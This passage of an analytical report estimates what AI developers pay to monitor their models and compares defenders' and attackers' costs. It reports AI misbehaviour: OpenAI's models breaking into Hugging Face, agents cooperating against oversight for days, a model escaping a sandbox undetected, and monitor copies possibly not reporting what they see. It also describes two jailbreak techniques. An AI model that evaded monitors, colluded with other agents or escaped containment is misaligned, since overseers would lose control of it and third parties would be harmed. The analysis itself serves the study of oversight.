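The six-day investigation cost about $330 for each of the 1,200 agents, and a $10 million inquiry would cost about $8,300 for each. If each agent cost $280 to run, like the one in the 1,000-message example, the six-day investigation cost a little more than running the agents, and the $10 million inquiry would cost about 30 times as much as running them. A developer could investigate only about one session in 3,000 this thoroughly if it wanted to keep the cost of such inquiries below 1% of what it spends on running agents.

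Platformer notes that OpenAI was not legally required to make so much detail public, and according to noze, the company did not pay for METR's work. A developer's own monitoring budget can therefore leave out much of the cost of finding out what went wrong. If outside organisations have to raise $10 million for each full inquiry, some incidents will probably get only a six-day one.

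## The total bill for a developer that monitors all its models

The table compares the three older kinds of monitoring with the three kinds of AI monitoring, as a basis for estimating what a developer would pay to monitor all its models.

| Case | What the monitor checks | Overhead | Measured against | Main cost | Coverage | Known reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detection | Network traffic | 2–5% for light inspection | Linux's own packet filtering | Labour | Partial, because of encryption and skipped transfers | 0.01% of one centre's alerts came from successful attacks |
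| Malware scanning | Files and programs | About 5% | Speed of office work | Waiting | Most files, often through stored results | Very few false alarms in laboratory tests |
| Content moderation at Meta | Posts, ads and accounts | About 22% in 2021 | Cost of delivering the service | Labour | Broad, but many lesser violations wait for a user report | Facebook's software detects 52% of violations |
| Anthropic's misuse classifiers | Prompts and replies | About 1% | Inference for one model | Compute | All exchanges, but only for weapons | One serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |
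| OpenAI's reasoning monitors | Reasoning and actions | About 20% | Monitored inference | Compute | Mainly research in which models use tools | Would have caught the July incident a day early |
| Monitors of long agent sessions | Whole sessions | About 1–36%, calculated | Cost of running the agent | Compute | From single messages to the full history | 94% of split-up attacks caught, with 10% of harmless sessions flagged |

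The three AI percentages are the easiest to compare, because each divides the cost of monitoring by the cost of running a model. But OpenAI doesn't necessarily spend 20 times as much on monitoring as Anthropic, because Anthropic's 1% leaves out the cost of monitoring its own agents, and OpenAI's 20% applies to an unknown share of its compute. The range for agent sessions is based on assumed prices, and its width depends mostly on how much of the history the monitor rereads.

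Meta's 22% includes reviewers' wages and other security work, so it can be compared with a developer's total bill but not with compute overhead. The antivirus percentage measures how much longer people wait, and the network percentage covers one step in handling packets, so neither helps much in predicting what an AI developer will spend.

The six can't be ranked by reliability because they were tested in different ways. Antivirus products were tested on a fixed collection of malware, while Anthropic paid people to look for new ways past its safeguards. The agent monitors were tested on artificial attacks, and OpenAI tested its monitors on an incident it had already learned from.

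### Compute for $10 billion of inference

Take a developer that spends $10 billion a year on inference. Light monitoring of everything, at Anthropic's 1%, costs $100 million. Heavy monitoring of everything, at OpenAI's 20%, costs $2 billion. A developer could also monitor the riskiest part heavily and the rest lightly. If h is the share of inference under heavy monitoring,

overhead = 20% × h + 1% × (1 − h) = 1% + 19% × h.

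If the developer heavily monitors the riskiest 15% of inference and lightly monitors the rest, the overhead is 3.85%, or $385 million. Heavy monitoring accounts for $300 million of that, so the definition of "risky" affects the total more than the efficiency of the light monitors does. Halving the cost of light monitoring would save about $43 million, roughly as much as moving 2% of inference from heavy to light monitoring.

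The 15% is a guess, and it may be too low for a company whose customers mostly run agents, because agent sessions use far more compute than chats. If agent sessions made up half of inference and all needed heavy monitoring, the overhead would be 10.5%, or $1.05 billion.

Ten billion dollars a year is a realistic inference bill for a large developer. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts OpenAI's inference costs at $8.4 billion in 2025 and gives a projection of $14.1 billion for 2026. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025, which also covers other expenses of running the service, was $7.5 billion. But according to leaked figures in The Decoder, inference cost $8.67 billion in the first nine months of 2025, or about $11.6 billion at an annual rate.

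Some of the disagreement may come from how companies and analysts classify free users. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) revised their estimates of OpenAI's costs after removing free users' compute from sales and marketing. The larger totals are probably the better guide because a monitor has to check free users' conversations too. With a total of $14.1 billion, the mixed plan would cost about $543 million.

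Anthropic's spending on serving customers is harder to estimate because it has grown so fast. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, of which less than a third, or under $3 billion, went on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). In the third quarter alone, the compute bill reached $9.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). If a third of that went on serving customers, Anthropic was spending on them at a rate of about $13 billion a year.

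However, the $385 million may leave out the most expensive part. These inference figures mostly concern customers, but OpenAI's 20% overhead is mainly for research. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives a forecast of $32 billion for model training in 2026. If we assume that a fifth of that pays for inference by models with tools, monitoring that inference at a 20% overhead would cost about $1.3 billion, more than three times the cost of the mixed plan for customers.

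### Adding human review

Suppose the developer handles a billion conversations a day. That is plausible for a service the size of ChatGPT, which had 910 million weekly users by early 2026, since it works out to about one conversation per user per day. If monitors flag 0.05% of conversations and every flag goes to a person, there are 500,000 flags to review each day. At five minutes each, that is about 41,700 hours of work a day, which would take about 5,200 reviewers working eight-hour shifts.

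At $30 an hour, this review costs $1.25 million a day, or $456 million a year. If each reviewer works 1,800 hours a year, allowing for weekends and holidays, the developer has to employ about 8,400 reviewers, compared with roughly 12,500 in Meta's EU report.

The annual cost is

365 × conversations per day × flag rate × share left to people × hours per flag × hourly wage.

Because the factors multiply, a tenfold change in any one of them changes the cost tenfold. In the table, anything not mentioned is the same as in the example above.

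| Case | Hours of review per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% flagged, five minutes each, no AI | 41,700 | $456 million |
| 0.01% flagged | 8,300 | $91 million |
| 1% flagged | 833,000 | $9.1 billion |
| One minute per flag | 8,300 | $91 million |
| 30 minutes per flag | 250,000 | $2.7 billion |
| AI settles 90% of flags | 4,200 | $46 million |
| AI settles 99% of flags | 420 | $5 million |
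| 1% flagged, AI settles 99% | 8,300 | $91 million |

A monitor that uses very little compute can therefore still have high labour costs. Claude's self-assessment on Fable 5 uses only a few extra tokens per conversation, but it wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. If people reviewed all of those flags at this scale, the developer would spend almost as much on reviewers as on inference. It would do better to pay for a second automatic stage.

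Such a stage costs little by comparison. An AI reviewer that reads 20,000 tokens per flag, at an assumed $2 per million tokens, costs four cents a flag, or about $7 million a year for 500,000 flags a day. The table probably overstates the saving, though, because the AI would settle the easy cases and leave the harder ones. If the 10% of flags left for people took 15 minutes each instead of five, human review would still cost $137 million a year.

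Developers seem to send people far fewer cases than in the example. Anthropic's 0.05% is the share of traffic that its classifiers refused in a trial, and a refusal does not need a reviewer. The monitors on the company's internal agents send people about 50 cases a week, compared with 3.5 million in the example. Anthropic evidently relies on automatic stages for almost everything, which costs little as long as those stages rarely clear something harmful.

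Whether the review is worth its price depends on how many real cases it finds. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful and the monitors catch 90% of those, 9,000 of the 500,000 daily flags are correct. The developer pays about $139 in wages for each harmful conversation it confirms. That seems a low price for finding someone who was planning a serious attack, but it seems poor value if most of the 9,000 were curious teenagers.

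A developer also needs staff to build, test and maintain its monitors. Anthropic spent $1.71 billion on personnel in the third quarter, including $1.1 billion in stock, according to Dina. If 5% of its personnel spending went to this work, the staff would cost about $340 million a year. Adding $385 million for compute and $456 million for review brings the total to about $1.2 billion, or 12% of the cost of inference. If AI settles 90% of the flags and reviewers spend 15 minutes on each of the rest, the total falls to about $870 million, or 9%.

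Both totals are well below Meta's 22%. But they leave out heavy monitoring of research, which could double the bill, and the cost of false alarms interrupting harmless work.

### Audited disclosure of compute

Outsiders could replace some of these guesses with measurements if companies published logs of how they use their chips. Dean and Larsen proposed this in November 2026 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Their main aim is to slow AI development by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable, but the logs would cover monitoring too.

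A company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into categories, convert its use of different chips into a common unit and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by including the disclosure in the safety framework required by SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, and later move it to financial filings or another channel where a false statement carries real liability.

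In the example, classifiers that check for misuse take 4% of compute before the reallocation and 11% after it. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of any company. Serving customers, including the part that the company later trains on, grows from 21% to 52% of compute. The classifiers use about a fifth as much compute as serving customers in both cases, so the increase does not represent stricter monitoring.

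A fifth of inference compute is close to OpenAI's overhead for heavy monitoring and about 20 times Anthropic's overhead for weapons classifiers. If the developer's $10 billion of inference were 21% of its compute, 4% of all its compute would come to about $1.9 billion a year. Light monitoring at 1% of inference would take 0.2% of all compute. A real disclosure could therefore differ greatly from the example, and that alone would not mean anything was wrong.

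The categories would also need revising before anyone could calculate a total for monitoring from them. "Safeguard classifiers" covers monitors that look for misuse, so a system like OpenAI's, which looks for misbehaviour by the company's own models, might fall into another category. The total could be calculated from the underlying log instead, because each monitoring job includes a pointer to the work it monitors. That pointer also makes it harder for a company to exaggerate its safety spending by labelling other jobs as monitoring.

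Accuracy is another difficulty. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%, even when companies have strong incentives to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than the entire entry for classifiers. They also say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

*How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier proposal from AI Futures Project, would go further and set a minimum share of compute for safety. Companies would publish all the code and results from that compute, with limited exceptions. This would discourage them from using it to get ahead of competitors, so auditors would not have to decide which projects counted as safety work. The publication rule would suit monitoring poorly, because publishing a monitor's details could help people evade it.

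A required minimum would also reward using more compute rather than being reliable. A developer could meet it by running an inefficient monitor, whereas Anthropic cut the compute its classifiers use by a factor of almost 30 without making them noticeably easier to bypass. It would make more sense for developers to publish their monitors' detection and false positive rates along with the compute they use.

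Anthropic has taken a step towards voluntary disclosure by publishing snapshot measurements of how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal systems so they can verify its safety practices.

### Who pays

OpenAI can afford to monitor its research for now, despite its losses. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The mixed plan would cost $96 million a quarter, less than 1% of that loss, and heavy monitoring of everything would cost $500 million, about 5%.

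Investors are therefore paying for OpenAI's monitoring, and they may not do so indefinitely. The Next Web reports that the company does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030 and is preparing to go public. It also cites Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom, who thought OpenAI's slowdown looked genuine but said market pressure would partly determine how long it lasted.

*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's adjusted operating margin fell to 15% in the same quarter, from 19%. The 15% margin is a profit of about $2.5 billion before stock-based pay and some charitable charges. In the $10 billion scenario, light monitoring of all inference would use 1% of that profit, the mixed plan about 4%, and heavy monitoring of all inference about 20%.

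Price competition has had a larger effect than any of these. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts cut Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Dina notes that Bloomberg attributed part of OpenAI's growth to "aggressive price cuts". A developer that is cutting prices to keep its customers will look for savings everywhere, including on monitoring, where customers rarely notice a drop in quality.

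Monitoring is harder to afford for companies with thin margins. A company that rents out computing for open-weight models might spend 80% of its revenue on inference and 10% on other costs, leaving a profit of 10%. The mixed plan would take almost a third of that profit. Heavy monitoring of everything would cost 16% of revenue and turn the profit into a loss. The company would have to either charge more than its competitors or monitor less.

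Anthropic used to commit itself to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It changed this commitment because of what its safety policy calls a collective action problem: if careful developers pause and others don't, "the developers with the weakest protections" set the pace. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing for its stock market listing, argues that the filing downplays Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Mowshowitz also concluded in October that the company would not slow down alone, but a month later it delayed training its next model and paused general releases of new frontier models without waiting for its competitors.

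Open-weight models are the hardest to monitor, because anyone who downloads one can run it without a monitor, and a user who wants to misuse the model has no reason to install a monitor. If an open-weight model is good enough for a particular crime, monitoring closed models mostly shifts that crime to the open-weight model. Spending on monitors therefore does the most good on models that are clearly more capable than any model available to download.

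Monitoring may survive competition from unmonitored alternatives. A bank whose agents can move money has its own reasons to monitor them, and it may pay 4% more to do so. It has much less reason to pay for detecting bioweapons research by the developer's other customers. Competition is therefore likely to reduce monitoring that protects other people sooner than monitoring that protects the buyer.

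### The cost of monitoring too little

A single incident can cost about as much as a year of monitoring. OpenAI says that securing its research systems after the July break-in involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". Two weeks of the $32 billion forecast for a year of training is about $1.2 billion. If a quarter of that compute sat idle during the two-week pause, OpenAI wasted about $300 million, close to the yearly cost of the mixed plan.

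Lost trust could cost even more. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. If an incident led customers to spend 2% less for a year, the company would lose about $1.4 billion, more than the whole $1.2 billion bill for compute, reviewers and engineers.

For a company that considers only money, monitoring is worth its price when

reduction in the yearly chance of an incident × cost of the incident > yearly cost of monitoring.

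If a serious incident costs $5 billion, roughly what the CrowdStrike outage cost Fortune 500 companies, monitoring at $1.2 billion pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of an incident by 24 percentage points. That is a lot to expect of any safeguard. If an incident costs $50 billion, a reduction of 2.4 points is enough. The financial case for monitoring therefore depends mainly on rare, very large disasters, whose probability nobody knows well.

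The CrowdStrike outage also counts against the argument, because the product that failed was a monitor, and adding blocking monitors to every model creates the same risk of an outage.

The developer also doesn't bear the full cost of a disaster. Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in by OpenAI's models, and CrowdStrike's customers bore most of the losses from its faulty update. If a developer expects to pay only a fifth of the cost of a $50 billion disaster, the $1.2 billion has to lower the yearly chance of one by 12 points, instead of 2.4, for the company to break even. A $1.2 billion safeguard that lowered the chance by 5 points would save society an average of $2.5 billion a year but the developer only $500 million, so a developer that considered only its own finances would not buy it.

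## Whether defenders' costs grow faster than attackers'

A developer that can afford $1.2 billion a year for monitoring today may not be able to keep paying if attackers can cheaply raise that cost. Defenders spend more than attackers in total. For large services, defenders' costs do not rise faster than attackers' as activity grows, but whether they rise faster as AI becomes more capable is unknown. People who argue that defenders cannot keep up often merge these three comparisons.

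All three are mainly about misuse. When a developer's own models misbehave, as in the July break-in at Hugging Face, the developer pays for both the attacker's and the defender's compute.

### Total spending

Defenders usually spend far more than attackers, and spam is the best-measured case. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how much spam it takes to make a sale in *Spamalytics*. They infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely), and changed the links in some of its spam to lead to harmless imitation websites. In one campaign, which advertised a pharmacy, almost 350 million messages over 26 days led 28 people to try to buy something, or one for every 12.5 million messages. By comparison, about one in 47 recipients responds to an advertising letter.

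The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,732. Kanich and colleagues handled about 1.5% of Storm's traffic, so they estimated that the whole campaign would earn about $3.5 million a year if it ran continuously, though they warned that 28 sales were too few for a firm estimate. Sending 350 million messages through a commercial spammer would have cost about $28,000, ten times the revenue. They inferred that Storm's operators were probably advertising their own pharmacy, and that their profits might be small enough that new defences could threaten them.

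Defenders spent far more on stopping spam than botnet owners earned from sending it. According to *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012), the botnet behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent over $1 billion on spam prevention. That is a ratio of about 370 to 1, but it compares a third of the spam with all of the defence. If the other two thirds were equally profitable, spam botnets earned about $8 million in total and the ratio was about 120 to 1.

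Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, found a similar ratio using a different method. They estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, including the time people spent dealing with it, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. The ratio was therefore around 100 to 1, and including costs outside the United States would raise it. In a working paper, Reiley and Rao (2012) estimated that the ratio for spam was three times that for car theft.

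These ratios compare what defenders lose or spend with what attackers earn. To compare spending on both sides, we can use an estimate, cited by Kanich and colleagues, of over 120 billion spam messages a day. At that volume, $1 billion a year of prevention is about $23 per million messages, and $200 million of revenue is less than $5 per million. Spammers could not have spent more than their revenue for long, so defenders were spending at least five times as much as attackers. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different years, but the gap is much smaller than 100 to 1.

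The imbalance can be far larger when attacks are rare, because a defender pays to check every harmless item and an attacker pays only for attacks. If every item gets the same check,

defenders' spending / attackers' spending = cost of a check / (base rate × cost of an attack).

If one item in 100,000 is an attack, and a check and an attack each cost one cent, defenders spend 100,000 times as much as attackers. If an attack costs $100 instead, defenders spend ten times as much. Spam was unusual because most email was spam, so checking harmless messages accounted for little of the ratio. Spammers' costs were low mainly because they used other people's computers. This calculation fits Anthropic's weapons classifiers much better, since almost none of the conversations they check involve weapons.

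The gap is smaller for some other crimes. Anderson and colleagues found that indirect losses and defence costs together roughly equalled the criminals' earnings for older frauds that had moved online, such as card fraud, but were about ten times those earnings for new computer crimes. The group's 2019 update, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, had similar results. Clayton (2019), one of the researchers, summed up the earlier figures in a talk, *Plus Ça Change*, as about ten cents per person in losses to pure cybercrime and about $100 per person in defence.

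### Why a high ratio is not evidence of failure

An effective defence can worsen the ratio of defenders' costs to attackers' revenue. Suppose filters cost $1 billion a year and spammers earn $200 million, a ratio of 5 to 1. If defenders spend another $100 million and spammers' revenue falls to $20 million, the ratio rises to 55 to 1, even though the spammers are nearly out of business. A perfect filter would leave spammers with no revenue, and the ratio would be infinite.

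Whether a defence is worth its price depends on how much harm there would be without it. Rao and Reiley note that spam would cost society much more than $20 billion without private investment in filters. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), an economist's reply to their paper, treats $8–20 billion a year as the price of letting anyone email anyone. Even the higher figure is only about $65 a year for each American, which many people would probably pay to keep email usable.

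Anderson and colleagues use the September 2001 attacks as an example of how a society can spend too much on defence. They cite estimates that the attacks cost at most $500,000 to carry out and that the United States had spent over $3 trillion in response by 2008. But the attacks also killed nearly 3,000 people, so spending more than $500,000 in response was not necessarily wasteful.

A high ratio is still a reason to look for a cheaper defence. Anderson and colleagues argued that a small number of gangs were behind many incidents, so arresting them would be better value than having everyone buy more antivirus software. The 2019 update again recommended spending less in anticipation of crime and more on responding to it, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *The Cost of Cybercrime*. An AI developer could apply this to fraud by investigating and banning the worst accounts.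 The same strategy would be a poor one against biological weapons, because the response might come after the attack.

### Costs as activity grows

Growth in users and traffic does not by itself make monitoring harder to afford. If traffic doubles, the monitors have twice as much to read, but the developer also has about twice as much revenue, and fixed costs such as red-teaming take up a smaller share of it. An attacker's costs stay the same if the number of attacks doesn't change. The defender's costs therefore grow faster than the attacker's, as Axelsson expected for intrusion detection, but the overhead percentage does not rise.

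The outcome is harder to predict when attackers and defenders both put in more effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that extra investment on both sides tends to help attackers at first and defenders later.

One of their models concerns zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. The software has N flaws. Each unit of effort finds one flaw at random, and a flaw that the defender finds is no longer useful to the attacker. If the attacker puts in A units of effort and the defender D, neither of them more than N, the attacker can expect to end up with

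zero-days = A × (N − D) / N.

The table shows the results for software with 100 flaws.

| Effort by each side | Zero-days the attacker ends up with | Effort an attacker would need for just one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 |

When both sides increase their effort from 10 to 50, the attacker gains because they mostly find different flaws. Beyond 50, the defender has found so many of the flaws that few are left for the attacker. The last column shows that the defender's costs rise faster at low effort and the attacker's rise faster at high effort. Going from 10 to 50 multiplies the defender's costs by five but less than doubles the price of a zero-day. Going from 90 to 99 costs the defender 10% more and makes a zero-day ten times as expensive.

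Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of invasions. A wall along half a border does little good because the invader can go round it, so a complete wall is much more than twice as useful. At high levels of investment, the defender wins if the number of places to attack is limited and the defender has the advantage wherever both sides are strong. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets these conditions.

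The zero-day model assumes that nobody adds new flaws to the software. In practice programmers add them constantly, so the defender has to find flaws faster than they appear. The model also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use similar tools and find similar flaws, the defender does better. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss Eric Rescorla's argument that attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders, which would make a defender's search nearly useless. The model gives a similar result when the defender puts in little effort, since finding 10 of 100 flaws spoils only a tenth of the attacker's discoveries.

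Malware scanning fits the pattern if defenders target methods instead of files. Attackers can produce unlimited new files, but they have far fewer ways to encrypt someone's documents or steal a password. Antivirus companies also share each detection with all their customers. The 7% rise in malicious files that Kaspersky reported for 2025 would add only about $32,000 to the earlier estimate of $460,000 a year for sandboxes.

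Shared spam defences also worked well. Kanich and colleagues checked 40,864 of Storm's infected computers against one widely used blacklist and found that 81% appeared on it at some point. Most of those were already listed before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam, and the rest were typically added within an hour and a half. Of the computers that never appeared on the list, more than three quarters had never reported delivering a message. A computer that sent a lot of spam was therefore likely to be listed quickly, and every email provider that used the list could then block it.

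Many smaller email domains seemed to have no effective protection, and spam kept reaching them. Reiley and Rao found that economies of scale in spam prevention helped concentrate email among a few large providers, so one drawback of better filtering was less competition.

Spammers also adapted to defenses. They responded to blacklists by using botnets, and to filters that looked for known messages by automatically rewording every message and sending more of them. Defenders then had more spam to process, but spammers' revenue stayed small. Similarly, payment fraud doubled between the 2012 and 2019 studies but fell slightly as a share of payments, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*.

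For a large service that can share what it learns, defenders' costs don't seem to grow faster than attackers' as activity increases. A large AI developer is well placed to benefit because it sees all the traffic to its models and can use one detected jailbreak to improve the monitor for every user. A company running its own copy of an open-weight model sees only its own traffic, so it may be in the same position as the small email providers.

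The main doubt is whether jailbreaks are as limited in number as the model requires. Attackers can word a request in endless ways, but they may have only a limited number of kinds of trick. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe two kinds that got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden question through a harmless document, such as a long computer program, and has Claude put them back together. In an obfuscation attack, the user has Claude disguise the answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". Both attacks became harder when the monitor read the prompt and the reply together. This one change therefore affected many possible prompts, just as a good behavioural rule catches many variants of malware.

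### Anthropic's classifiers as a test of rising capability

To find out whether defenders' costs rise faster than attackers' as AI improves, a developer would have to measure the overhead needed to maintain the same detection and false positive rates over successive generations of models, while attackers' tools also improved. Anthropic's tests of its misuse classifiers come closest to such a series of measurements.

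Defenders did well in those tests. The production system used about 1/43 as much compute as the exchange classifier, and testers found fewer serious vulnerabilities in it per attempt, although the evidence for the production system is limited.

The hours it took to find an attack are less encouraging at first sight, at 27, 100, 33 and 30 for the four systems in turn. But these are different statistics:

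| System | Hours | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 27 | Average for four universal jailbreaks |
| Exchange classifier | 100 | The only universal jailbreak |
| Two-stage cascade | 33 | Average for high-risk vulnerabilities, none of them universal |
| Production system | 30 | The only high-risk vulnerability, also not universal |

A universal jailbreak had to work on all eight questions, so it was harder to find than a high-risk vulnerability, which had to work on only six. The drop from 100 to 33 hours therefore doesn't mean the cascade was three times easier to break. These figures also exclude the time spent by testers who failed. One tester found the production system's vulnerability in 30 hours, but all the testers together spent about 1,736 hours.

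Jailbreaks can also make the answers attackers get less accurate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 very hard science questions with four options each, and it got 74.2% right. When they disguised the questions and answers with two real attack methods, the score fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Guessing would score 25%, so the first method removed most of Claude's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half. This protection will weaken as models improve, because a much stronger model could lose half its advantage and still be dangerous.

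In these tests, Anthropic's engineers improved the classifiers faster than the testers improved their attacks. But the testers were mostly people working by hand, so we can't infer much from the tests about attackers with AI as good as the defenders'.

### AI that finds and repairs software flaws

Attackers and defenders use similar tools to find flaws in software. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, teams built systems that find and repair flaws without human help. *SoK* (2026), a review of the competition, describes how the systems used language models on real open-source projects written in C and Java. The organisers planted flaws in the code so they could count how many each system found.

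In the August 2025 final, a successful task, such as demonstrating or repairing a flaw, cost about $152 on average. DARPA compares this with the rewards that companies pay people who report flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is a little generous. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending of $359,000, including $82,000 on language models, and 54 different planted flaws found, or about $6,600 per flaw. This is higher than the cost per task presumably because several teams found the same flaws. The systems also found 18 real flaws. Repairs took an average of 45 minutes.

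Spending more on language models may have helped teams place higher. Trail of Bits (2025), whose system came second, reports that the top two teams spent the most on them and that the third-placed team spent about half as much. Three teams are too few to prove that spending helped, and attackers could also spend more.

The results improved quickly between the semifinal in August 2024 and the final a year later. The share of planted flaws found rose from 37% to 86%, and the share repaired rose from 25% to 68%. (The presentation gives 77% and 61% for the final. Both pairs fit the same counts, 54 found and 43 repaired, if one uses a total of 63 flaws and the other 70.)

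If we put these percentages into Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a year of very rapid progress favours neither attackers nor defenders. Suppose software has 100 flaws, and an attacker's system is as good at finding them as the defenders' systems but finds them independently. With the semifinal results, the attacker finds 37 flaws and the defenders have repaired a quarter of those, which leaves 28 unrepaired. With the final results, the attacker finds 86 and the defenders have repaired 68% of those, which also leaves 28.

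If both sides find the same flaws, the attacker has only those that the defenders found but failed to repair. The defenders are then better off in both years than in the first case, as the model predicts, but the number of flaws left to the attacker still rises from 12 to 18. In either case, better repair would help the defenders most. If they repaired all 86 flaws they found, the attacker would have 12 left in the first case and none in the second.

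Real attackers would probably do somewhat worse than this at first, because they have to turn a flaw into a working attack. But a repair protects nobody until users install it, which can take months, and a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was. *SoK* also identifies limitations the systems have yet to overcome. The competition therefore shows that AI has made defence much cheaper, but not that it has made defence cheaper relative to attack.

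An AI developer could use the same approach on its monitors by having one model search for jailbreaks and then training the monitors on the ones it finds. But a retrained monitor may still miss a reworded version of the same attack, whereas repairing a program usually fixes a flaw permanently.

### Monitors weaker than the models they watch

The cost of monitoring could rise much faster if monitors have to keep up with the models they monitor. One way to measure this is to vary the monitor while keeping the agent the same. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, the smallest of four monitors missed more than half of the prompt injections and the largest missed almost none. The difference was much smaller for attacks that a user had split into innocent-looking requests.

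UK AISI's sandbox test instead compared different monitored models. The newest one escaped the weakest sandbox undetected far more often than earlier ones did. Together these results suggest that detection gets worse as the gap between monitor and model widens, but neither study measured how quickly this happens across many gap sizes.

As models grow, monitoring stays the same percentage of running costs if the monitor can remain a fixed fraction of the model's size. The percentage rises if that fraction has to grow, for instance because stronger models hide harm in ways that only an equally strong monitor can detect.

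The developer of the world's most capable model also has no stronger model to use as a monitor. It can use a copy of the same model, but the copy may have the same blind spots, and it may not report misbehavior that it detects in the original. OpenAI's agents cooperated with one another for days in July. The developer could also use several weaker monitors, more human review or a stronger sandbox, but a comparison of model sizes leaves out the cost of these measures.

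### What could push the overhead up or down

If the cost of running a model falls by 90%, using it to monitor other systems and using it to write jailbreaks both become 90% cheaper. Attackers may gain more, because people still do much of the work of attacking. At an assumed $50 an hour, the 1,736 hours that testers spent on Anthropic's production system were worth about $87,000. If an AI model could do the same work in the same 198,000 attempts at five cents each, the work would cost about $10,000.

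However, the developer could run such a search first and fix what it found. It can also ban accounts, and an account that sends thousands of suspicious prompts is easy to notice. Attackers could avoid being noticed by practising on an open-weight model, if the attacks that work there also work on the closed one.

Probes get relatively cheaper as models grow, but this matters very little now, because almost all the cost already comes from later stages.

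Longer sessions and unwritten reasoning push the other way, because the monitor has to examine more of what the model does. If the first stage costs almost nothing and reading a token costs about as much as writing one,

overhead = share escalated × relative size of the monitor × number of times it reads the text.

The table starts with a system whose overhead is close to that of Anthropic's classifiers, and the job gets harder with each step.

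| Change | Share escalated | Monitor's relative size | Readings | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | One fifth | 1 | 1% |
| The monitor has to be as large as the model | 5% | Equal | 1 | 5% |
| It also has to read everything three times | 5% | Equal | 3 | 15% |
| The probe also becomes half as selective | 10% | Equal | 3 | 30% |

None of these changes is extreme, but multiplied together they raise the overhead by a factor of 30. Anthropic saved about that much by redesigning its classifiers, so engineers could perhaps offset the increase with another improvement of the same size. But Anthropic's savings were on chatbot conversations about weapons, where the harm is in the text. It is unknown whether developers can save as much on agents that work for days and write down little of their reasoning.
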